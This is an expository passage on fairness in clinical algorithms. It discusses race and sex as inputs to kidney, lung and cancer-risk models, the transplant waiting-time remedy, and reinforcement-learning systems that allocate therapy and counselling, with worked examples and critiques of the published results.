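In these cases, as with recalibration, the original predictions were worse than they needed to be for some group. The model had been trained on too few such patients, relied on a shortcut, lacked a useful variable or misestimated their risk, and the correction addressed that fault. Levelling down is more likely when a developer demands equality from a model that is already close to the best its data allow.

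Developers can't always know in advance which situation they are in, but they can report each group's results before and after a correction. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that fairness research usually reports only the difference between groups. In the lung cancer example, that difference is zero under both corrections, although the model misses 40 cancers under one and 80 under the other.

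## Should a clinical model be told a patient's race or sex?

The simplest proposed fix, called fairness through unawareness, is to remove race, sex or another sensitive variable from a model's inputs. Two patients whose records differ only in that variable then get the same score, but the model's scores may still be wrong more often for one group than for another.

Deleting race often fails to remove its influence, because other variables, such as neighbourhood, insurance and past use of care, carry much of the same information. For example, the care-management software that predicted cost put Black patients at a disadvantage without using race. A neural network can also predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, where there may be no separate variable to delete.

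Deleting race can also do harm if an entry in the record means different things in different groups.

### When the same record means different things

Suppose a family history of a certain cancer raises a person's risk from 2% to 10%. Two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 with a family history, so each group will have 36 cancers. Doctors recorded all 200 family histories in group A but only 50 in group B.

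| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with no family history on record | 800 | 950 |
| Cancers among them | 16 | 31 |
| Their actual risk | 2.0% | 3.3% |

A model without group membership as an input gives all 1,750 of these people the average risk, 47 in 1,750, or 2.7%. That is too high for group A and too low for group B. If doctors offer screening above 3%, nobody without a recorded history gets it. A model with that input predicts 3.3% for group B, so doctors offer them screening. The two groups are biologically identical in this example, so group membership helps only because it indicates how reliable the record is.

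*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) looked for this effect in a study of 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White ones to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% versus 4.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop the disease within ten years. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants but made no difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98).

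The team then built two models that predicted cancer from age, sex, family history, earlier screening and habits such as smoking. One also used race and could give family history a different weight for Black participants. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White ones, and the model with race was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the model without race, and 74.4% under the model with race. Leaving race out could therefore have meant fewer Black patients getting screened.

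Adding race barely improved the ranking of patients within each group. The AUROC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. Race also stood in for more than missing family history, because Black participants who reported no family history still had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of similar White participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this to several causes, including less screening and poorer access to care. Underreporting alone also can't easily explain why family history didn't predict cancer in Black participants, since in the invented example underreporting weakened the link in group B without erasing it. Probably some of the reported histories were also wrong, or chance played a part.

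### Taking race out of the kidney equation

The United States transplant system banned the use of race in estimating kidney function on a single date, which created something close to a natural experiment. The formulas are much simpler than a neural network, but researchers fit them to patient data in the same way.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. This rate is hard to measure directly, so laboratories use equations to estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other people with the same measured kidney function. The equations therefore raised the estimate for Black patients, by 21% in a 1999 version and 16% in a 2009 version, according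 to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023), which defends the practice.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race. For a patient with raised creatinine it is

estimate = 142 × (creatinine / k)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

where creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre and k is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The table applies three versions to a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5. It also gives the median error of each version in a test on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose kidney function researchers had measured directly. All figures are in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

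| Equation | Estimate if he is Black | Estimate if he is not | Median error, Black people | Median error, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with race | 20.6 | 17.8 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race adjustment dropped | 17.8 | 17.8 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 19.2 | 19.2 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

A patient can start building up time on the transplant waiting list when the estimate falls to 20. This man qualified under the 2009 equation only if he was not Black, but he qualifies under the 2021 equation whatever his race.

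For Black patients, the new equation's median error is about as large as the old one's, but in the opposite direction. For everyone else the median error is larger, and the difference between the groups' errors has more than doubled. The case for the change therefore depends on which error does more harm. An estimate that is too high delays diagnosis, referral and a place on the waiting list, and Black Americans are over three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure.

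Removing race from the kidney-function equation would change the diagnosis or disease stage of millions of people. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* summarises projections by a team led by James Diao. About 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and 584,000 would move to a more advanced stage. Among other adults, 5.5 million would lose their diagnosis and 4.6 million would move to a milder stage. Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan (2022), in *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*, estimate a lower total of 5.5 million people changing stage. In their data, only Black people moved to a worse stage and only non-Black people moved to a milder one.

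A lower estimate of kidney function doesn't always benefit the patient. *National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations* (2022) estimates that, under the new equation, about 41,800 more Black adults would qualify for referral to a kidney specialist, but 246,000 could no longer donate a kidney and 222,000 would need lower doses of some medicines. About 1.47 million other adults would no longer have their doses reduced. If the new equation overestimates their kidney function, some of them will get too high a dose. A single equation is therefore unlikely to be best for both drug doses and transplant lists.

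### Giving back the waiting time

From July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for American transplants, required hospitals to use estimates of kidney function that don't include race. This did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late, so in January 2023 the OPTN ordered every kidney transplant programme to search its Black candidates' old laboratory results. If a past estimate was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it, the hospital had to apply to backdate the patient's waiting time to the date of that test.

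HealthDay's *Wait-time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* (2026) reports the main evaluation, which covered 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 people had been credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy began, allowing for existing trends. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. For everyone else it changed by 0.6, which could have been chance. Afterwards the rates in both groups declined slowly and in parallel, so Black candidates kept their relative gain.

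The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that a doctor not involved in the study told the journal's readers that the policy apparently "did not harm individuals of other races". This may be right, but any harm would have been hard to see. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 Black listings would have meant only about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for the larger group of other candidates. Any priority those candidates lost had come from a formula that kept Black patients off the list for longer.

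Official figures are consistent with this. OPTN (2024) found that, after the switch to kidney-function estimates that don't use race, the share of kidney transplants that went to Black recipients rose by 1.8 percentage points, and a newly listed Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year rose by 3.2 points. Deaths on the waiting list also fell, but they fell in every group, so the policy may not have been the cause.

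Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any waiting time back. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues show why in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), a study of a large Chicago transplant centre. The centre reviewed 274 Black candidates. Of these, 109 got time back, ranging from one month to 21 years, but another 104 had no suitable old results in the centre's records. Some had probably been tested elsewhere, at an emergency department or a commercial laboratory. Others may have learned of their illness only when they needed dialysis, and so had no earlier tests. The remedy therefore worked best for patients who already had regular care.

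### Lung function

The equations for lung function raise the same question, but nobody has the equivalent of a direct measurement to settle it. A patient blows into a spirometer, and doctors compare the volume of air with the norm for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations from 2012 also used race because, as *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* notes, Black people in reference studies had lung function 12% to 15% lower than White people of the same age, sex and height. Replacements published in 2022 in effect use an average across racial groups.

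Suppose the norm is 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height, and both blow out 2.9 litres. The White man is at 73% of his norm and the Black man at 83%. Doctors typically treat anything under 80% as abnormal, so only the White man's result is abnormal. With a shared norm of 3.75 litres, both are at 77%, so the Black man's result becomes abnormal and the White man's looks milder.

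Diao's team also projected that this change would bring benefits and burdens to both groups. Annual payments for lung disability could rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. About 754,000 Black adults could fail the lung standard for firefighters, and 1.27 million White adults could newly pass it. Many of these people do not want to be firefighters, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. In an earlier study, surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient when they saw results calculated without race. Forgoing surgery could spare some patients dangerous complications but deny others a cure.

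Accuracy does not settle whether to include race, because the two sets of equations predicted breathlessness, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, with AUROCs differing by about 0.01 at most. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* also found no advantage for race-specific equations in predicting breathlessness or lung damage on CT scans. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a firefighter or a veteran is judged by a single one. At the usual threshold, removing race from the equations detects more true disease in Black patients but also causes more false alarms, and it does the reverse in White patients.

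The underlying dispute is about why the supposedly healthy Black volunteers who supplied the norms had smaller lungs. If polluted air or poverty had already damaged their lungs, a separate norm makes that damage look normal. But a shared norm leads to diagnoses of disease that isn't there if the difference is harmless. Researchers have not established how much of the difference is due to each cause.

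### Race and the choice of label

In Zink and colleagues' study, the label was whether a person developed cancer. Using race is riskier when the label is a decision that doctors made. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two neural networks, one with race and one without, to predict whether the hospital would admit a patient, using data from 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. Both networks used vital signs, main complaint, age, sex, time and mode of arrival, and the nurse's rating of urgency.

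Adding race barely changed performance, with an AUROC of 0.838 without it and 0.839 with it. But on average it raised the predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. When the team gave the networks equal numbers of patients from every group, the shifts for these three groups changed in size but not direction. The shifts nearly vanished when the team shuffled the race labels at random, so the information about race caused them.

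The hospital had admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. White patients may have been sicker in ways that the inputs did not capture, in which case race made the predictions more realistic. Or doctors may have sent home Black and Hispanic patients whom they would have admitted if they were White, in which case race helped the model reproduce those decisions. The records fit both explanations. Since including race adds so little accuracy, a hospital has little reason to risk repeating biased decisions.

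Some developers go further than adding race and train a separate model for each group. Behmard, Koshechkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*, using data on about 30,000 patients to predict whose kidney disease would get much worse within five years. A single network that did not use race underestimated the risk of Black patients by 3.8 percentage points on average. Separate networks for Black and White patients reduced the error to 0.5 points or less, with about the same AUROC (0.80 versus 0.79).

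The separate networks still flagged the two groups very unequally. They flagged 61% of the Black patients who got worse but only 33% of the White patients who did. Among patients who did not get worse, they falsely flagged 17% of Black patients and 4% of White patients. Some inequality was unavoidable, since 28% of Black patients and 20% of White patients got worse. Behmard and colleagues write that positive predictive value was about 64% in both groups, but their own counts give 58% for Black patients and 67% for White patients. With the single network, it had been 68% for Black patients and 59% for White patients. If the counts are right, the separate networks reversed that gap instead of closing it, and better calibration is their only clear benefit.

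### What race and sex stand in for

Opponents of using race as an input argue that it is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. A single coefficient treats all Black patients alike, regardless of their ancestry, build or diet. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* adds that the kidney adjustment delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Many critics fear that such adjustments lead doctors to see Black bodies as different, and so make inferior care seem normal.

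Williams replies that a variable does not have to be biological to improve a prediction, and that the adjustment came from measurements of kidney function, not from a theory about muscle. In the United States, people's own description of their race matches their continental ancestry more than 96% of the time. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* notes that supporters of race as an input also fear that removing it could make predictions worse for everyone, especially minority patients. Zink and colleagues' results support this concern, at least for screening.

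But some of Williams's evidence supports the other side. The American adjustment does not suit Black people in several African countries, which Williams suggests is because they have less muscle on average than Black Americans. In a small French study, differences in muscle explained almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and White patients. If so, race is a proxy for muscle, and a test that depends less on muscle would make adjusting for race unnecessary.

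Blood tests can also measure cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys filter. Equations that estimate kidney function from both cystatin C and creatinine, without race, are more accurate than those that use creatinine alone, and their errors differ less between Black patients and others.

Sex has caused less controversy, although the 2021 kidney equation still relies on it heavily. The 60-year-old man in the example has an estimate of 19, while a woman of the same age and creatinine level has an estimate of 14. This 25% reduction is larger than either of the old race adjustments. Williams sees no statistical reason to accept age and sex as inputs but not race. The practical reason for using sex is that men have more muscle on average, but the average misleads for a very muscular woman or a frail man. Creatinine also falls in transgender women after transition and rises in transgender men, so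 adjusting for the sex on record may shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues used neither race nor sex. Their equation was more accurate than the commonly used ones in groups of patients from Europe, the United States and Africa. The equivalent for family history would be to record whether anyone had asked the patient about it and whether the patient knew the answer. A model could then distinguish patients with no affected relatives from those nobody had asked, so including race would be less necessary.

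## Can a system that learns from patients' results raise benefit and narrow gaps at once?

Most of the models described so far make predictions, and someone else decides what to do with them. A reinforcement-learning system uses a rule, called its policy, to recommend an action for each patient. It then observes a numerical result, called the reward, and uses it to improve later recommendations. Gajane and colleagues base their case against "inevitable flaws" on such a system, which decides how much of a therapist's time each patient with chronic pain should get. They found a version that was best for both men and women, but they tested it on simulated patients who did not have to compete for a therapist.

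### How the system chooses a session

Cognitive behavioural therapy for pain helps patients change the thoughts and habits that make pain more disabling. It is a safe alternative to opioids, but it takes many sessions and therapists are scarce. Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) reported that only half of the patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had access to a trained therapist. Their paper, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, describes a planned trial of a system that would adjust therapist time to each patient's progress.

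Gajane and colleagues treat this task as a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to find out which one pays best while playing, and never learns what the other machines would have paid. "Contextual" means that the system gets some information about the situation before each choice. For each patient, the pain system repeats these steps every week:

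1. The patient answers daily automated phone calls about steps walked, pain, sleep, practice of therapy skills, and how much pain interfered with enjoyment of life and with general activity. The system averages the answers over the week.
2. The system picks a recorded message from the therapist, a 15-minute phone session with the therapist, or a 45-minute one.
3. It calculates a reward from the patient's reports.
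4. It updates its estimate of how well that type of session works for patients with similar reports.

The reward adds two scores, each between 0 and 0.5. One is based on the change in step count and the other on the average of the two interference answers, presumably reversed so that less interference gives a higher score. The system then deducts 0.02 for a 15-minute session and 0.06 for a 45-minute one, because these sessions use therapist time.

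Suppose a patient would score 0.20 for steps and 0.25 for interference after a recorded message, for a total of 0.45. A 45-minute session is better only if it would raise the total above 0.51 before the deduction. If the interference half of the score is spread evenly over its 0-to-10 scale, each point on the average of the two answers is worth 0.05. The session would then have to lower that average by more than 1.2 points, or raise the steps score by more than 0.06.

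A system that always picked the session with the best record so far might never discover that another one works better. LinUCB, the standard algorithm that Gajane and colleagues used, deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

score of a session = predicted reward + α × uncertainty

The predicted reward is a weighted sum of the patient's reports, with separate weights for each type of session. Uncertainty is high when few similar patients have had that type of session, and α, here 0.3, sets how much the system experiments. Suppose the predicted rewards are 0.45 for the recorded message, 0.47 for the short session and 0.46 for the long one, with uncertainties of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. Adding α times the uncertainty to each predicted reward gives scores of 0.510, 0.485 and 0.490. The system picks the recorded message, despite its lowest predicted reward, because trying it would provide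 the most information.

### The trial behind the data

The trial's results appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022, and Neuroscience News reproduces the abstract. Piette's team randomly assigned 278 VA patients with chronic back pain to one of two ten-week programmes. One offered ten 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist, and the other offered whichever session the system chose each week.

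| | Sessions chosen by the system | Ten 45-minute sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |
| Clinically meaningful improvement in disability after six months | 37% | 19% |
| Clinically meaningful improvement in pain intensity after six months | 29% | 17% |

The system used less than half as much therapist time as standard therapy. The main aim was to show that it was not appreciably worse on a 24-point disability scale, and the results met that aim at three and six months. At three months, average disability was 0.72 points lower with the system, but this difference could have been due to chance.

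This is good evidence that such a system can maintain or improve average results with fewer staff. It gives almost no evidence about women, because 248 of the 278 patients were men. Women made up 12.5% of the 168 patients in the system's group, or 21 people, which leaves about nine women in the comparison group. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 94 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 37% versus 19% among women alone. With the same proportion of women as this trial, it would have to recruit more than 1,700 people.

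The savings could still help narrow existing gaps. With the same therapists, a health system could treat about twice as many patients, and people who now go without therapy have the most to gain. But the trial did not test who would get the extra places.

### Six sets of patient information

Gajane and colleagues used the records of the system's group to test whether the information the algorithm receives affects how men and women fare. They compared six sets of features, none of which included the patient's sex.

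The records contain only the reward for the session each patient had. The team built a simulator to estimate the rewards for other sessions. For each type of session, they worked out weights that turn a patient's reports into an expected reward, then added random noise. They generated extra patients from the average reports of men and women at each stage of the programme, again with noise. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 50,000 weekly interactions each. The trial could have supplied at most 1,680 interactions, about 210 of them with women.

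| Set | Information left out | Men's mean reward | Women's mean reward | Women minus men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 0.446 | 0.457 | +0.011 |
| 2 | Both answers on pain interference | 0.434 | 0.416 | −0.018 |
| 3 | Interference with enjoyment of life | 0.439 | 0.427 | −0.012 |
| 4 | Interference with general activity | 0.442 | 0.430 | −0.012 |
| 5 | Sleep quality and duration | 0.455 | 0.458 | +0.003 |
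| 6 | Whether the patient met the step goal | 0.439 | 0.426 | −0.013 |

Women did worse than men whenever the algorithm lacked an interference answer or the step goal. The reward is made up of these quantities, so an algorithm without them predicts it poorly. With all the information, women did better than men. When only the sleep answers were left out, both sexes did slightly better still, perhaps because the algorithm had fewer weights to learn, and the gap between them was too small to detect.

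Average reward is an awkward measure of fairness here because it partly reflects how much pain patients have. A group in worse pain would get a lower average reward even if the system always chose the best session. Gajane and colleagues therefore also counted how often the algorithm chose a session other than the best one. With set 2, this happened in 15.9% of men's sessions and 16.6% of women's. With set 5, it happened in 12.2% of men's and 12.0% of women's. In every set, the two measures agreed on which sex, if either, was worse off.

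### An algorithm that picks its own information

Developers usually don't know in advance which features will work best, so Gajane and colleagues built an algorithm with two levels. Each week, the upper level picks one of the six feature sets, and the lower level runs LinUCB with that set to pick a session. The reward then updates both levels.

The upper level uses Thompson sampling. For each set, it keeps a range of plausible average rewards, draws one value at random from each range, and uses the set with the highest draw. It usually chooses a set with a good record, but sometimes chooses one with few results so far. Clinicians can supply the starting ranges if they have an opinion about which information matters.

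The team defined the best set by an equal weighting of benefit and fairness. One simple way to write this is

score = ½ × average reward − ½ × gap between men and women

With women as 12.5% of patients, three of the sets score as follows.

| Set | Average reward, all patients | Gap | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.011 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.018 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.003 | 0.226 |

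Set 5 wins under any weighting, even one that ignores fairness completely, because it had the highest reward for men, the highest reward for women and the smallest gap. No trade-off between benefit and fairness arose among the six sets, so the experiment could not show how the algorithm handles one.

If there had been a trade-off, this formula could have favoured a worse set. For example, a seventh set might give women the same 0.458 as set 5 but give men 0.535 instead of 0.455. It would raise the average by 0.070 and the gap by 0.074, so it would score lower than set 5. Following the formula would then mean rejecting a large benefit for men that doesn't harm women, which is the same fault as levelling down. The two-level method doesn't depend on this formula, and a developer could replace it with one that maximises the reward of the worse-off sex.

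The algorithm eventually learned to use only set 5, but it took a long time. When the starting ranges were fairly close to the truth, it chose set 5 in 56.4% of the first 10,000 interactions. The share was 73.7% in the second 5,000, which implies about 39% in the first 5,000. With worse starting ranges, the share over the first 10,000 was 46.2%. On a ten-week programme, 5,000 interactions means 500 patients, about three times as many as the system had in the trial. A clinic would do better to choose the features in a simulation beforehand than to give its first few hundred patients worse care while the algorithm learns which set to use.

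### From simulated patients to real ones

Gajane and colleagues report p-values between 0.012 and 0.047 for the gaps in the five sets other than set 5. These p-values account only for variation between runs of the simulator. They show that the gaps were not accidents of its random numbers, but they can't show that a different group of veterans would have produced the same gaps. A researcher can make such a p-value smaller just by running the simulator more often. For example, set 5's gap of 0.003 had a p-value of 0.36 with 100 runs, but if the averages had stayed the same over 1,000 runs, the usual test would have found it significant.

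The gaps are also small. The largest, 0.018, corresponds to a difference of about a third of a point out of 10 on both interference questions. Gajane and colleagues say its clinical significance is unclear. They tested other combinations of features but present these six as "particularly insightful", so the results in the table may not be typical.

A more basic limit is that all the data on women come from 21 veterans. The simulator's weights, as the team describes them, depended on the type of session but not on the patient's sex, so a man and a woman with the same reports would get the same expected benefit from the same session. If women respond differently to a recorded message, the simulation would not show it. The team adds that women treated by the VA differ substantially from women elsewhere, and that it did not examine what happens if one sex answers the daily calls less reliably.

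Finally, the study compared men and women under six versions of one algorithm, but it did not compare any version with the difference between men and women in ordinary pain care. It therefore did not test the suggestion that patient data may help with long-standing differences in treatment.

The study does show, more narrowly, that the choice of features was enough to reverse which sex did better, even with the same algorithm and the same simulated patients. For each of the four feature sets with which women did worse, adding the missing information removed their disadvantage and also raised men's rewards. This is what one would expect when a disparity comes from missing information, and it is a reason not to assume that such a gap is inherent in the technology.

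### Opioid counselling and counterfactual fairness

Piette also worked on a trial called PowerED, in which a similar system allocated counselling to people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, the system chose among a recorded call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, and a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. Wang, Shi and colleagues used the records of 207 patients to look for a policy that would allocate counsellors more fairly (*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, 2025).

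Their standard is counterfactual fairness, applied to the choice of session instead of to a prediction. Given the same past sessions, a change of group must not alter a patient's chance of getting any action:

P(action a, had the group been z) = P(action a, had the group been z′), for every action a and all groups z and z′

A policy can violate this directly by using the patient's group, or indirectly by using patient reports that group membership has influenced. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. A system that relies on these reports may underestimate Hispanic patients' need for live calls.

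Their remedy is to estimate what each patient would have reported as a member of every group. Suppose Hispanic patients report an average pain of 4 and other patients 5. A Hispanic patient who reports 4.5 would, by this estimate, have reported 5.5 as a non-Hispanic patient. The policy receives both numbers. A non-Hispanic patient who reports 5.5 produces the same pair, so the policy has to treat the two patients alike. After the first week, earlier pain and sessions affect what patients report, so the estimates become more complicated and the method has to work forward one week at a time.

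This calculation makes sense if the groups' reports differ because one group under-reports its pain, but it hides the greater need if one group really is in more pain. Suppose women average 6 and men 5 because a painful disease is more common in women. A woman at 6 and a man at 5 then produce the same pair of numbers and get the same session, although she is worse off. The method also assumes that group membership shifts reports by an amount that does not depend on a patient's other unrecorded characteristics, which Wang and colleagues admit may be too restrictive in practice.

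They compared four policies. Unfairness is the share of decisions that would change if only the patient's group changed, so 0 is perfectly fair. Value is the estimated total reward over time, where each week's reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported opioid risk score. Each cell gives unfairness first and value second.

| Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
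| Uses the patient's group | 0.44; 57.09 | 0.59; 57.29 | 0.61; 57.20 | 0.39; 56.87 |
| Leaves the group out | 0.10; 57.01 | 0.10; 57.21 | 0.08; 56.96 | 0.21; 57.00 |
| Corrects the reports | 0.06; 57.05 | 0.08; 57.11 | 0.07; 56.95 | 0.16; 56.93 |
| Chooses at random | 0.00; 56.61 | 0.00; 56.66 | 0.00; 56.53 | 0.00; 56.54 |

The policy that used the patient's group tended to favour younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. Correcting the pain reports made the decisions much fairer, with almost no loss in value, but leaving the group out had already achieved most of that improvement. For sex, unfairness was 0.61 with the group included, 0.08 with it left out, and 0.07 with the reports corrected. The correction helped more with ethnicity, as one would expect if ethnicity influences how people report pain.

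The bigger problem is in the value column, where choosing sessions at random came within about 1.2% of the best policy for every attribute. If careful choices are barely better than random ones, a fairness correction has little value to lose, so the small loss here is weak evidence of what would happen in a programme where the choice of session matters more. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, where they could set how strongly group membership affected patients, the policy that used group membership did achieve a higher value than the fair ones.

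### Limiting the gap directly

Another method restricts how far the two groups' average rewards may differ, without changing the reports. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, look for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose gap is no larger than a chosen limit ε. Whenever the gap exceeds ε during training, the algorithm raises the weight on the worse-off group's rewards to 1 + λ and lowers the weight on the better-off group's to 1 − λ, and λ grows for as long as the gap is too large. If λ exceeded 1, the better-off group's weight would become negative, and training would reward the algorithm for making that group's results worse. Guo and colleagues warn about this and note that a developer can cap λ.

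They applied the method to 320,120 records of reminders to collect a prescription. The system chooses one of 12 times to send each reminder, and the reward is whether the patient picks up the medicine.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old records | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Policy with no limit on the gap | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Policy with a limit | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

This study comes closer to answering this section's question than the pain study does, because the old records show how men and women fared before. Without a limit, the new policy helped both sexes but nearly doubled the gap between them. With a limit, both gained six points and the gap stayed at its original size. So the method raised benefit but did not narrow the gap. Compared with the policy without a limit, women did one point worse and men two points better. All the figures for the new policies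 are estimates, because nobody sent reminders at the new times.

Tightening the limit on the gap can lower the average reward. In one of the team's tests, the system used census data to guess whether a person had a high income. With no limit, the average reward was 0.787 and the gap between men and women was 0.172. The average reward was 0.802 when the permitted gap was 0.10, 0.776 when it was 0.07, and 0.709 when it was 0.05. In other tests the constrained policy did as well as the unconstrained one or slightly better, so the effect on reward depends on the data as well as the limit.

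### When everyone draws on the same supply

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation where equality is bound to lower the total reward. The system moves around a network and earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step, depending on which of three groups it visits. The most rewarding policy is to go to the group that earns 0.3 and stay there. As Eaton and colleagues raised the minimum reward that every group had to receive, the groups' rewards became more equal and the total fell.

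Suppose a nurse can visit one of three districts each day, with the same three rewards and no travel time. Always visiting the third district produces a reward of 0.3 a day but leaves the other two with nothing. To give the districts equal rewards, the nurse has to spend about 55% of days in the first, 27% in the second and 18% in the third. Each district then gets about 0.055 a day, and the total falls by nearly half, to 0.164.

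Eaton and colleagues argue for replacing equality with minimax fairness, which here means maximising the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose an equal policy gives each group a reward of 0.05. The policy that is best for the worst-off group gives that group at least 0.05, and every other group gets at least as much. So no group can do worse than under equality, and some may do better. In the nurse's case the two policies are the same, because any extra visit to one district leaves fewer for another.

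The pain simulation avoided this conflict because it penalized the use of therapist time but did not limit it. The system could give a 45-minute session to every patient for whom the benefit exceeded 0.06, so a session for a woman never took one from a man. A real clinic has a fixed number of therapist hours. Once they are full, the choice of session becomes a polar decision, in which patients have competing claims. Better information can still help both sexes by directing long sessions to the people who benefit from them, and the trial's savings in therapist time make the conflict less severe. But when the hours run out, a policy that gives women more therapist time can leave less for men, whichever features the system uses.

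### Estimating results from old records

Wang's and Guo's teams evaluated their policies without trying them on patients. This method, off-policy evaluation, becomes unreliable when a group is small or the new policy differs a lot from the old one.

One method reweights the old records. Suppose a health system used to give 45-minute sessions to 10% of a certain kind of patient, and a new policy would give them to 50%. Each recorded 45-minute session then counts five times. With 210 weekly records from women, as in the pain trial, about 21 long sessions would carry half the weight of the estimate, so a few women who had an unusually good or bad week could change the result. Another method fits a model that predicts the reward of any session for any patient, then averages its predictions. This is more stable, but a model fitted mostly to men may be wrong about women.

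Guo and colleagues use a combination called a doubly robust estimator:

estimated value = average of [predicted reward of the new choice + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward of the old choice)]

The weight is the new policy's chance of making the recorded choice divided by the old policy's chance of making it. The second term uses recorded outcomes to correct the model's mistakes. Errors in the model or the weights do less damage than they would if the estimate relied on only one of them, but a small group still supplies few corrections.

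*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) shows how little such estimates may reveal. It describes a system that recommends how to contact people on Medicaid who have complex needs, using one of nine options, from a text message to a home visit. A separate model first predicts each person's risk of an adverse event. The system then learns only from records below a risk threshold, which count as safe. To make the system fairer, each group has its own threshold. One version sets the thresholds so that the same share of every group's records counts as safe. The other gives each group the highest threshold that keeps its rate of recorded harm within two percentage points of a common target.

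Counting an equal share of each group's records as safe can allow a higher risk in a sicker group. Suppose 90% of one group's records have a predicted risk below 3%, and 90% of a sicker group's records fall below 8%. If the share is set at 90%, a risk of 7% counts as safe in the sicker group, while 4% counts as unsafe in the other. The version based on harm avoids this, but in Basu and colleagues' data it counted at least 99.6% of every racial group's records as safe, so it excluded almost none.

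The estimated value was −0.165941 with equal shares, −0.165941 with one threshold for everyone, and −0.165938 for a policy that copied what staff had done before. Basu and colleagues warn against reading much into these ties, so they are not good evidence that fairness leaves benefit unchanged. The reward is zero unless something bad happens, which is rare, and their estimator uses only a few simple features, so it can hardly distinguish one policy from another. When they tried a neural network instead, the estimates ranged from −4.3 to 4.2 depending on the run. The reward can never be above zero, so the positive estimates are impossible.

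Estimates for small groups were even less certain. With the doubly robust estimator, the 95% interval for 713 White patients ran from −0.151 to −0.107. For 99 Asian patients it ran from −0.224 to −0.103, nearly three times as wide and consistent with results much worse than White patients' or slightly better. As Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, "a noisy parity result is not evidence of equal effect." One disparity was clear despite the noise and the equal shares of safe records. The interval for patients recorded as "other" ran from −0.235 to −0.180, entirely below that of White patients.

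Small groups also have less protection under this method. If a group has fewer than 200 records for setting its threshold, Basu and colleagues use the general threshold instead, because a separate one would be unstable. That is statistically sensible, but the fairness rule may then not apply to the groups whose results are hardest to check.

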